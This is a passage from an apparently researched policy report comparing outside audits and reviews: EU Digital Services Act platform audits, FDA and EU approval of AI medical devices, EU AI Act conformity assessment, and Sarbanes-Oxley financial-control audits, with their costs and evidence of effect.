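In the second round, in late 2025, 23 services published audits. KPMG counted the opinions on each duty and found that negative opinions had fallen from 11 to 6 per cent of the total, positive opinions had risen from 72 to 79 per cent, and positive opinions with comments had fallen from 17 to 15 per cent. KPMG called this a "steady improvement", but it audited several platforms in the first round and so has an interest in the audits appearing to work.

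The share of services with a negative overall opinion barely changed, from 84 per cent in the first round to 83 per cent in the second. This is possible because one remaining failure is enough for a negative overall opinion. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 18 out of 19 reports with a negative conclusion. The 84 per cent figure is lower, probably because some auditors failed a platform on one duty but gave no overall opinion.

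Results for individual duties moved in both directions. The table gives KPMG's figures for the share of opinions that were negative.

| Duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| All duties | 11% | 6% |
| Giving users reasons for restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
| Avoiding manipulative design | about 26% | 5% |
| Offering a feed without profiling | 22% | 0% |
| Telling people what happened to content they reported | 15% | 43% |
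| Giving priority to reports from officially approved bodies | 0% | 23% |

Several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether, a simple way to obey the ban on profiling them. Others added contact points for users or translated their terms into more languages, though often only partway through the audit year.

Better paperwork probably explains part of the rise in positive opinions. Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessments and linked each risk to a countermeasure. A company can satisfy these auditors by writing down what it already does. In the second round, auditors still asked mainly for more formal documentation of how platforms assess new products. Good records can help a company find and fix problems, but they do not show that users encounter less harm.

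Auditors may also have become more lenient. None gave a negative opinion on recommendation systems in the second round, although KPMG reports that many platforms still explained too little about how they weigh different factors. Auditors may have given some faults a negative opinion one year and only a comment the next. But if auditors had become more lenient in general, that would not explain why they became much harsher about late or missing replies to people who report illegal content.

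Withheld opinions can also make the overall results look better. KPMG's three percentages add up to 100 in each year, so it seems to have left out cases without a conclusion. Suppose auditors reach 100 conclusions, 11 of them negative. If they withhold five of those 11 the next year and nothing else changes, 6 of the remaining 95 are negative, or 6.3 per cent. Auditors withheld opinions in both rounds, so this would lower the negative share only if they withheld more in the second. X's change of auditor contributed to such an increase.

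That change cannot explain the whole fall. X's report was one of 19 in the first round, so if each report contained about the same number of opinions, X could have accounted for at most about 5 of the 11 percentage points. Even that would have required X to fail every duty, and FTI passed it on some. The four newcomers also affected the average. One of them, the pornography site Stripchat, was the only service to receive a fully positive opinion.

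Wikipedia's results show how much the counting method matters. It was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round but had the highest share of them in the second. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG copied that opinion to every duty within the article, so one failure could count several times.

The third round of reports began to appear in late November 2026, and some were still missing on 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir published their early reading. Most companies now measured their child protection against guidelines that the Commission had issued in July 2025, and generative AI featured in their assessments of many kinds of harm. Google added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though the Commission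 was investigating X's own chatbot, Grok, over such images.

No comparable count of opinions exists yet for the third round. That round covers more duties, because auditors must now also check compliance with new rules on researchers' access to data and, for companies that signed it, a code of conduct on disinformation, so a higher share of negative opinions would not necessarily mean that platforms had got worse.

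### Costs

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that complying with EU digital rules costs large US firms $2.2 billion a year. The total, published in CCIA's *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (2025), is based on an average of $430 million for each of the five largest firms. This industry estimate covers several laws, including the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition.

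The Digital Services Act accounts for about $750 million of the total, according to CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025). Divided equally among five firms, that would be $150 million each. The $750 million covers compliance with the whole Act, including complaint handling and publishing moderation data, and CCIA does not say how much goes to audits. Even if the estimate is accurate, it is only an upper limit on what these firms spend on audits.

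CCIA's headline figure of up to $97.6 billion a year is even less informative about audits. About $62.5 billion of it is potential fines, and $32.9 billion is estimated lost revenue. By comparison, the Commission has fined X €120 million and AliExpress €550 million under the Digital Services Act.

Platforms also pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee, which the Act caps at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. This fee funds the Commission's own work and does not cover the auditor's fee or the staff time that an audit takes.

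The audits probably delay launches very little, because the auditor examines a past year and a platform does not need a positive opinion before it launches a feature. The Act separately requires platforms to assess risky features before launch, but they do this themselves. Disclosure may harm platforms more than delay does. Facebook's report revealed how many violations lead to a suspension, which could help abusive users stay just below the limit. X's report made the auditor's criticism public while the Commission was investigating the same conduct.

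### Audits and the rest of the law

Zornetta found that first-round auditors identified material errors in nearly every platform's moderation statistics. Regulators and researchers rely on those figures, and before the Act nobody outside the companies could verify them. Auditors gave fewer negative opinions on several of these reporting duties in the second round, though such opinions remained common.

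Platforms do not have to act on an audit finding. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument, but only the Commission or a court can compel a change. The clearest concessions so far came from the Commission's own inquiries. After the Commission requested information, TikTok withdrew a programme that rewarded people for using its app, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive personal data.

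The effect of the audits is therefore hard to separate from that of the regulator. Comparing platforms just above and just below 45 million users would not help, because direct supervision by the Commission and the duty to assess risks begin at the same size as the audit requirement.

The effect on public trust is just as uncertain, because KPMG and the researchers studied the reports and not the platforms' users. Few users are likely to have read the reports. Scott and Jahangir describe them as long, legalistic and often hard to understand, and their publication, Tech Policy Press, built an AI tool to help people search them.

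## Approval of AI medical devices by outside reviewers

Most makers of medical AI need an outside reviewer's permission before they can sell their product, whereas platforms covered by the Digital Services Act can launch a feature first and be audited later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995, and its public list had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three-quarters are for radiology.

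The true number is probably higher. The FDA finds these devices mainly by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, and it cautions in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive.

Congress has exempted some health software from review, including programs for hospital administration and healthy living, and some programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can independently check the basis for the advice. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their product counts as a device, and that the FDA has recently become somewhat more lenient about wellness and advice software. As with hiring software in New York, a vendor may be able to avoid review by changing what its product is meant to do.

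### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices fall into the middle-risk class and take the 510(k) route. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and test performance. Of the 1,614 devices on the list, 1,553 came through this route.

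A device of low or moderate risk with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route, in which the maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Forty AI devices have taken this route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence and often trials. Only 21 AI devices have taken it.

The table combines fees from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* for the year from October 2026 with waiting times from its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The waiting times are averages for all devices, not just AI ones, submitted in the year to September 2024. The FDA has decided almost all of those submissions. The average wait for premarket approval excludes the few applications that went to a panel of outside experts.

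| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 144 days |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 248 days |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 320 days |

For applications from the following year, the averages so far are 141, 278 and 240 days, but the last two could change noticeably because more than a tenth of those cases are still open. The FDA's radiology office, which handles most AI devices, averaged 150 days on that year's 510(k) applications. The office also reviews ordinary scanners, so its average is only a rough guide to the wait for AI devices.

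The regulator accounts for only part of the wait. The FDA aims to decide a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer questions. In the latest full year, the average application spent 76 days with the agency and 66 with the company. The company spends some of its time on tests that the reviewers asked for, and some of it may be due to a poor application.

The analyst firm BTIG found longer waits, averaging 156 days for 510(k) clearances and 599 days for premarket approvals in the first half of 2026 (as reported by MedTech Dive, 2026). BTIG grouped devices by when the FDA authorised them, so its averages include applications that had been waiting for years. A few such cases raised the 599-day average, which covers only 23 approvals.

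### What it costs to go first

Small firms get about three-quarters off the application fee, but no discount on testing, paperwork or staff. A study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that 67.8 per cent of the 740 companies with an authorised AI device had only one. Some of these may be large firms with a single AI product, and the study could not count companies that gave up before applying.

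Delay may cost more than the fee, particularly for the first company to bring a new type of device to market. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern used FDA records to compare the first high-risk device in each product category with later ones. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review. Stern roughly estimated the cost of such a delay at more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

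Stern found that technical novelty explained little of the longer wait pioneers faced. Reviews became faster once the FDA had published guidelines on what evidence it wanted for a type of device, which suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about the requirements. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they were least able to afford the wait.

Stern studied high-risk devices, few of which use AI, but later entrants also have an advantage on the FDA's other routes. The maker of a new type of moderate-risk AI device pays the De Novo fee, almost seven times the 510(k) fee, and waits months longer on average. Once the FDA grants the De Novo request, a competitor can name that device as its predicate and use the cheaper 510(k) route. De Novo devices may need more scrutiny for reasons other than being first, so the gap in average waits does not measure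 the delay caused by going first.

### Updating a model after approval

The FDA's rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same once on sale. A significant change generally requires a new application, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could improve every month. In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, under which the FDA approves certain future changes in advance.

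Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker's plan describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without applying again.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on images from two brands of scanner. In its plan, the company might commit to retraining the model for a third brand, testing it on 1,000 new scans and releasing the update only if the model misses no more strokes than before. If the update passes, the company can release it straight away, saving a $28,653 fee and perhaps five months of waiting. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, which the plan does not mention, it has to apply again.

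Such plans reduce the temptation to save up improvements, but the company runs the tests itself, and no outsider approves each result before release. The plans also cover only changes the company chooses to make. A model's accuracy can fall without any update, for example when a hospital buys new scanners or begins to see different patients. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has asked the FDA whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use, while some companies and experts consider its existing powers sufficient.

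No device on the list uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested assessing generative AI devices somewhat like medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic. The agency accepted comments on the paper until 19 October.

### What similarity does not test

A 510(k) clearance establishes that a new device is about as safe and effective as an older one, called its predicate, but not that either device helps patients. A program that finds lung nodules can be cleared by matching its predicate's accuracy on stored scans, even if nobody has checked whether patients live longer when doctors use it. The predicate may have been cleared in the same way, so a series of clearances can trace back to an early device that had little testing. The predicate can even be a device that its manufacturer has voluntarily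 recalled.

For *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 per cent), a statement that no such study had been done for 218 (24 per cent), and neither for the other 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were described as randomised trials, and about half had no stated design. Fewer than a third of the studies reported results separately for men and women.

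Evidence about how AI medical devices affect patients' health is rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials linked to every AI device authorised by December 2025 and found them for 34 devices. Only three of those trials mainly measured outcomes such as deaths, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the rest measured diagnostic accuracy.

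The title of that study overstates its findings. The researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and an automated search of medical journals, so they would have missed a trial that appeared in neither. Also, not every device needs evidence that it saves lives. If a program measures a heart chamber as accurately as a specialist but in less time, a study of accuracy and speed may be enough. The FDA also points out that its public summaries omit most of the information that makers may submit. Reviewers may therefore have seen better evidence than is available to researchers or to doctors choosing between products.

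### Recalls

A recall suggests that a fault got past the reviewers, although the fix may be as simple as a software correction. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3 per cent, had been recalled, with 182 recall events between them, most over errors in diagnosis or measurement.

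Of the 182 recall events, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research had found for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests that more testing before sale would have caught some faults. Even so, the researchers estimated that 96.6 per cent of new AI devices get through their first year without a recall.

Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after they adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. A later study by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, casts doubt on how much of that gap is due to the missing validation. It used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, 43 of which had been recalled. Its raw figures also showed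 a higher recall rate for devices with no clinical study (7.8 per cent) than for those with one (2.6 per cent).

The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues took other features into account. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (plausible range 1.6 to 16.8 per cent) and a 3.7 per cent chance with one (1.2 to 12.7 per cent). These ranges are too wide to show whether clinical testing made a difference.

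Hardware was a much stronger predictor of recalls. Makers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1 per cent of those that were software alone. Equipment such as a scanner can also overheat or break. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so if makers of such equipment are also less likely to run clinical studies, the results will overstate the risk of not having a study.

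Recall counts also depend on who is looking for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but had 92 per cent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that their devices are more widely used, so more doctors can notice and report faults, while a bad device that few hospitals use might never be recalled.

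None of these studies measures what FDA review itself achieves, because they include no comparable devices that went on sale without review. Comparing recalls between review routes doesn't help much either, because the 510(k) route accounted for 42 of the 43 recalled devices in the 2024 data but also for 97 per cent of all the devices.

Refusals give some idea of what review keeps off the market, which may include products that would have helped patients. The FDA accepted for review 72 De Novo requests of all kinds from the year to September 2024. It granted 29, declined 18 and closed 12 without a ruling, and makers withdrew the other 13. Refusal is much rarer on the 510(k) route, where the FDA found that about 4 per cent of the devices it ruled on in the following year were not equivalent.

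Windecker and colleagues write that strong FDA oversight helps maintain public trust in medical AI, but they did not measure trust. Measuring it takes studies such as a 2026 experiment on patients and AI device labels.

### The European route

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies do most of the reviewing. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, makers can certify most lowest-risk devices themselves but need a notified body to review the rest. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into the higher-risk classes, so most medical AI needs outside review.

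The maker chooses and pays a notified body, although national authorities supervise these bodies. The notified body audits the maker's quality controls and examines the technical and clinical evidence for the device, or for a sample of devices if the maker makes several of moderate risk. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, normally for up to five years, and the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. The notified body then returns for yearly checks and must approve significant changes.

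Too few notified bodies were ready for the new rules, and a long queue formed. By October 2022, these bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to figures collected by the European Commission. The EU responded in 2023 by giving makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates. In a 2022 industry survey, the trade association MedTech Europe put the usual wait at 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as under the old rules. Its members wanted the rules relaxed, so they had a reason to emphasise delays.

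That wait is roughly three times the average for a 510(k) clearance, but a European certificate usually involves an audit of the company as well as the product. Costs are also hard to compare, because notified bodies set their own prices. Researchers can learn less about the quality of devices in Europe because, as Windecker and colleagues note, it has no public list of AI devices like the FDA's.

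### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends conformity assessment to "high-risk" AI systems outside medicine, including software for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing. Vendors of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

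Most vendors of these systems can do the assessment themselves. A company that sells résumé-screening software checks its own quality controls and documents, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database, but doesn't need an outsider to examine the product before sale. New York's law is far narrower but requires an independent auditor for the same kind of software.

The main exception among the listed uses is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces. A vendor of such a system needs a notified body to assess it unless the vendor has fully applied official technical standards, in which case it may do the assessment itself. For AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices, the Act as adopted has the product's usual notified body check the AI requirements during its normal review, without a separate review. A substantial change to a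 high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the vendor specified the change in the original assessment. American change control plans work similarly.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards were late, and in July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

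All figures for the cost of complying with the EU AI Act are forecasts. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value in total. A company with no quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it develops its products) would pay much more. According to the study behind these estimates, setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and running it would cost about €71,400 a year.

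The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, used the study to argue that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It warned that a small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system could have to pay up to €400,000, roughly the study's highest set-up cost plus one year's running cost. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the original study, replied that the think tank had misread it. They said a company needs only one quality system however many products it sells, and many companies already have one. They added that their highest estimates assumed a vendor that was not already doing any of the required work, and that the costs applied only to high-risk AI systems.

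The reply undermines the €31 billion total more than it undermines the warning about small firms. A start-up with no quality system, whose only product is high-risk, would have to pay for the whole set-up out of that product's sales. Its first-year bill could be €400,000, though most of that would go on internal procedures rather than outside review.

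## Audits of financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American public companies to assess the procedures they use to keep their accounts accurate. Larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to test those procedures. Researchers have had more than twenty years to measure what Sarbanes-Oxley costs, while the cost figures for the EU AI Act are still forecasts. The researchers have good evidence that the burden is heaviest for small companies, and weaker evidence on how much the audits improve accounts.

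### Why Congress passed the law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Both companies went bankrupt, and Arthur Andersen had audited both. Until then, auditors had answered only to state licensing bodies and a weak system of self-regulation, as Coates and Srinivasan explain in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), a review of more than 120 studies of the law.

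Auditors also sold consulting and other services to the companies they audited. In 2002 these services brought in about half of auditors' income from those clients. The Act banned many of them and had a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, hire the auditor, though the company still pays. It is unclear how much the ban helped, because most researchers have found no sign that fees for these services made accounts less reliable.

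Section 404 of the Act covers internal controls, which are procedures for preventing or catching errors and theft, such as having two people approve every large payment. Under Section 404(a), managers must state each year whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. Under Section 404(b), the company's auditor must test those controls and give its own opinion, called an attestation.

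A company can publish an unfavourable audit opinion and keep operating, much as an employer in New York can keep using biased hiring software after an audit. But shareholders and lenders read these opinions, and most companies respond. Coates and Srinivasan cite research by Johnstone and colleagues on 733 companies that disclosed a serious weakness in the three years to 2006. Within a year 59 per cent had fixed it, though 30 per cent were still reporting the same weakness after three years.

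### What happened at the $75 million threshold

Companies with a public float (the value of the shares held by outside investors) of less than $75 million do not need the auditor's attestation, but their managers must still report under Section 404(a). The SEC, the stock-market regulator, postponed the attestation requirement for these companies several times, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. Congress and the SEC later exempted many newly listed companies and some with low revenue.

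In 2004 only companies above this threshold had to comply, so *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) could compare near-identical companies just above and below it. Complying raised audit fees by 86 per cent, or about $528,000 for an average company in the sample. That extra fee alone was about 0.4 per cent of the company's market value of about $135 million in a single year.

Iliev also looked for signs of manipulated earnings by studying accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as a sale the customer has not paid for. Accruals depend partly on managers' estimates, so managers can easily use them to inflate profits. Companies that had to comply reported lower accruals, including the portion that their ordinary business did not explain. This suggests that they inflated profits less, but nervous managers and auditors could also have made honest accounts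 too cautious.

Investors seem to have thought the law was not worth its cost for small companies. These companies' shares rose when the SEC extended the deadline, and Iliev concluded that compliance reduced their market value overall. But Whitehouse (2017) reported on a later study suggesting that the exemption left investors no better off.

Iliev's result has two limits. In 2004, smaller American companies could delay complying with all of Section 404, so comparing them with larger ones measures the combined effect of the managers' report and the auditor's attestation. The result also comes from the first year of compliance, when everyone was still learning.

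### How the cost changed

The consultancy Charles River Associates estimated that Fortune 1000 companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on complying with Section 404 in the first year. Surveys found that costs fell by 15 to 40 per cent in the second year. In 2007 regulators replaced the auditing standard with a simpler one that let auditors concentrate on the main risks, and costs fell by roughly another quarter. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the attestation, about 30 per cent of their audit fees.

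The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published newer figures in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). It followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year they lost it. Fees had risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a practice audit.

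Iliev's 86 per cent and GAO's 13 per cent are not directly comparable. Many companies in GAO's sample were probably much larger than those near Iliev's cutoff, so a similar amount would be a smaller share of their fees. GAO also cautions that its sample does not represent all companies and that auditors do not bill separately for the attestation.

Larger companies pay more in total but a smaller share of their revenue. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, in which companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance work. Those with more than $10 billion spent an average of about $1.8 million. Average spending would be about 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion, and less than 0.02 per cent for one with more than $10 billion.

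Smaller companies paid more for audits relative to their revenue. According to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, GAO found in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth more than $1 billion. These are total audit fees, so some of the difference would exist without Section 404.

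Companies and regulators disagree about whether costs are still rising. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that its audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the regulator's demands, but officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Protiviti's surveys found that internal costs stayed fairly flat from 2016 to 2023.

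Critics also feared that the law would make managers too cautious to invest. American companies did cut investment compared with British and Canadian ones after 2002. But Albuquerque and Zhu found a similar fall among companies above and below the $75 million threshold, and it had begun by 1999. The comparison with foreign companies alone would have suggested that the law caused the fall.

### Companies that avoid the audit

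Some companies near the threshold seem to have made themselves look smaller. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that they temporarily pushed down their market value in the quarters used to measure it under the SEC's rules. One method was to understate earnings, which lowered the share price. Companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to do this. Researchers comparing companies above and below the threshold can reduce the resulting bias by grouping them by their size before the rule was announced.

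Other companies "went dark", meaning they deregistered their shares and stopped filing public reports. Leuz and colleagues counted 370 cases from 2002 to 2004, compared with 114 from 1998 to 2001. These companies tended to be small, with poor prospects and weak accounting, so investors may have lost information about the companies they most needed to watch.

The evidence on buyouts, in which private owners take over a listed company, is less clear. More small companies went private after 2002, but their median value was only $23 million, and most never had to get an attestation. Buyouts followed a similar trend in Britain, where the law did not apply. Cheap credit may explain them just as well as Sarbanes-Oxley does. Fewer small companies joined the stock market, but that decline began in 2001 and did not reverse when Congress exempted small firms.

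### Did the accounts become more reliable?

If attestation works, audited companies should need fewer restatements, which are corrections to accounts they have already published. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, reproduced by GAO, only partly support this prediction.

| Type of company | Attestation required? | Average share making a major restatement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Small, excluding newly listed companies | No | 2.5% |
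| Medium-sized, excluding newly listed companies | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large | Yes | 1.5% |
| Newly listed companies with a special exemption | No | 4.0% |

Small exempt companies restated slightly less often than medium-sized ones that had the audit. Newly listed companies restated most often, but they are young and may have less experienced accounting staff. Exempt companies look worse in other data, where they made 62 per cent of all restatements in 2023. None of these figures isolates the effect of the audit. The number of restatements, like the number of medical device recalls, also depends on who is looking for mistakes.

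Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that auditors' share of the frauds detected at public companies rose from 6 per cent before the Act to 24 per cent afterwards. Many other changes came at the same time, including tougher enforcement by the SEC and new stock-exchange rules. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that accounts had probably improved since 2002 but that researchers had not firmly shown the Act to be the cause.

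Investors used the information from the audits. Ashbaugh and colleagues found that the yearly return shareholders demanded rose by 0.93 percentage points when a company first disclosed a weakness in its controls. It fell by 1.51 points when a company fixed its weaknesses, and by 1.16 points when a company that seemed likely to have a weakness received a clean opinion. A higher return makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, so companies had a strong incentive to improve their controls.

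GAO also cites evidence that newly listed companies with reduced duties sold their first shares at a larger discount, which suggests investors trusted their figures less. But Congress had relaxed several disclosure rules for these companies at once, so the missing attestation may explain only part of the discount.

Studies of how the whole stock market reacted to the Act have produced conflicting results. Zhang found that share prices fell in response to events that made the Act more likely to pass, while Jain and Rezaee found that they rose. The two studies used different events, and some of Zhang's dates coincided with other bad news.

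Companies seem to value the audits more for improving their controls than for improving their reputation. In a 2013 GAO survey, 80 per cent of the companies that replied said the audit had benefited their controls, 30 per cent said it had raised investors' confidence in them, and 16 per cent thought it had helped them raise money. More than half said they had greater confidence in the accounts of other companies that had the audit. If that is right, some of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for the audit.

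Disclosing weak controls can also increase a company's legal risk. Rice, Weber and Wu studied companies that had to restate their accounts. Those that had disclosed weak controls beforehand were more likely to face lawsuits and SEC penalties than those that had not. This may be because companies that had not disclosed weaknesses could plausibly say they had not known about them.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the attestation by raising the main threshold to a public float of $2 billion, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*. In a letter opposing the plan, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) noted that it would exempt about 1,600 companies, or 58 per cent of those now covered. The companies still subject to the full rules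 would hold 93.5 per cent of the market's public float, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. In 2011, by contrast, SEC staff found no specific evidence that savings would justify exempting companies with floats of $75 million to $250 million (Claims Journal, 2011).

### Who inspects the auditors

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that sets auditing standards, inspects auditors and can punish them. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be auditors, and approves its budget. The board collects fees from public companies, so it doesn't need funding from Congress or auditors as paying clients.

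The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others every three years. Inspectors choose a sample of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. If not, the audit counts as deficient, even if the company's accounts later prove correct. The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

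| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The four largest firms had a combined deficiency rate of 8 per cent in 2025, down from 20 per cent the year before. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer for the board for 12 years, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. The SEC had also replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that the board may have removed some findings, because audit firms can contest them in private before a report is published, but he admits that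 this is speculation.

A lenient new board is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The board's acting chair announced better preliminary results in 2025, before the first new members took office in February 2026. The rate was also low in 2020, at 12 per cent, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. But outsiders cannot check the draft reports, so they cannot tell how much of the fall reflects better auditing.

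There is better evidence that inspections drove out weak auditors. After the Act, 607 of 1,233 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies. DeFond and Lennox found that the firms that left had done poorer work than those that stayed, and that clients of the departing firms got better audits from their new auditors. Companies did not seem to use the inspection reports when choosing an auditor.

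### The expectation gap

The expectation gap is the difference between what an audit checks and what the public thinks it guarantees. An auditor gives "reasonable assurance", not certainty, that the accounts contain no major errors. The auditor tests a sample of transactions and may miss a well-hidden fraud. A clean opinion doesn't mean the business is sound either, because a company can accurately report a bad investment.

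The 2008 financial crisis exposed this gap. The investment bank Bear Stearns received a clean audit report on 28 January 2008 and collapsed on 14 March. Other banks failed or needed rescue within months of a clean report. Auditors seem to have noticed some of the danger, since they charged higher fees to banks with riskier loans between 2005 and 2007. But they had little room in the standard audit report to warn the public.

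Misunderstanding does not excuse every audit failure. Managers at Lehman Brothers used short-term deals to make the firm's debts look smaller, and a court-appointed examiner found enough evidence for a court to conclude that EY, its auditor, had fallen short of professional standards.

Opinions on internal controls have a similar weakness. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to restate their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34 per cent of them. The other 66 per cent had received favourable opinions, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public, so investors in these companies usually got no early warning from the auditor. The study does not show that most favourable opinions are wrong, because it leaves out companies that did not have to restate their accounts.

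### Lessons for AI

In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) use financial auditing as a model. They want governments to require AI audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under official oversight. Some proposals would create an AI version of the PCAOB. In both fields, clients have little reason to drop a careless auditor, so inspecting the auditors could help with AI as it did with financial audits.

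As under Sarbanes-Oxley, AI audits may also burden small vendors most, and first-year costs may be a poor predictor of later ones. Sarbanes-Oxley audits became cheaper partly because auditors and companies repeated similar work every year under a stable standard. Farley and Lansang note that AI has no universally accepted auditing standards. If regulators had to rewrite the tests for each generation of models, vendors might keep paying first-year prices.

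Financial accounts are easier to audit than AI models. They describe a period that has ended, and an auditor can compare them with bank statements, contracts and invoices. A vendor can change a model a week after the audit, and people can use it in ways nobody tested. An auditor can still check whether the vendor followed its own safety procedures, which is closer to what Section 404 requires. That check depends on records the vendor made at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and independent verification, oversight begins too late.

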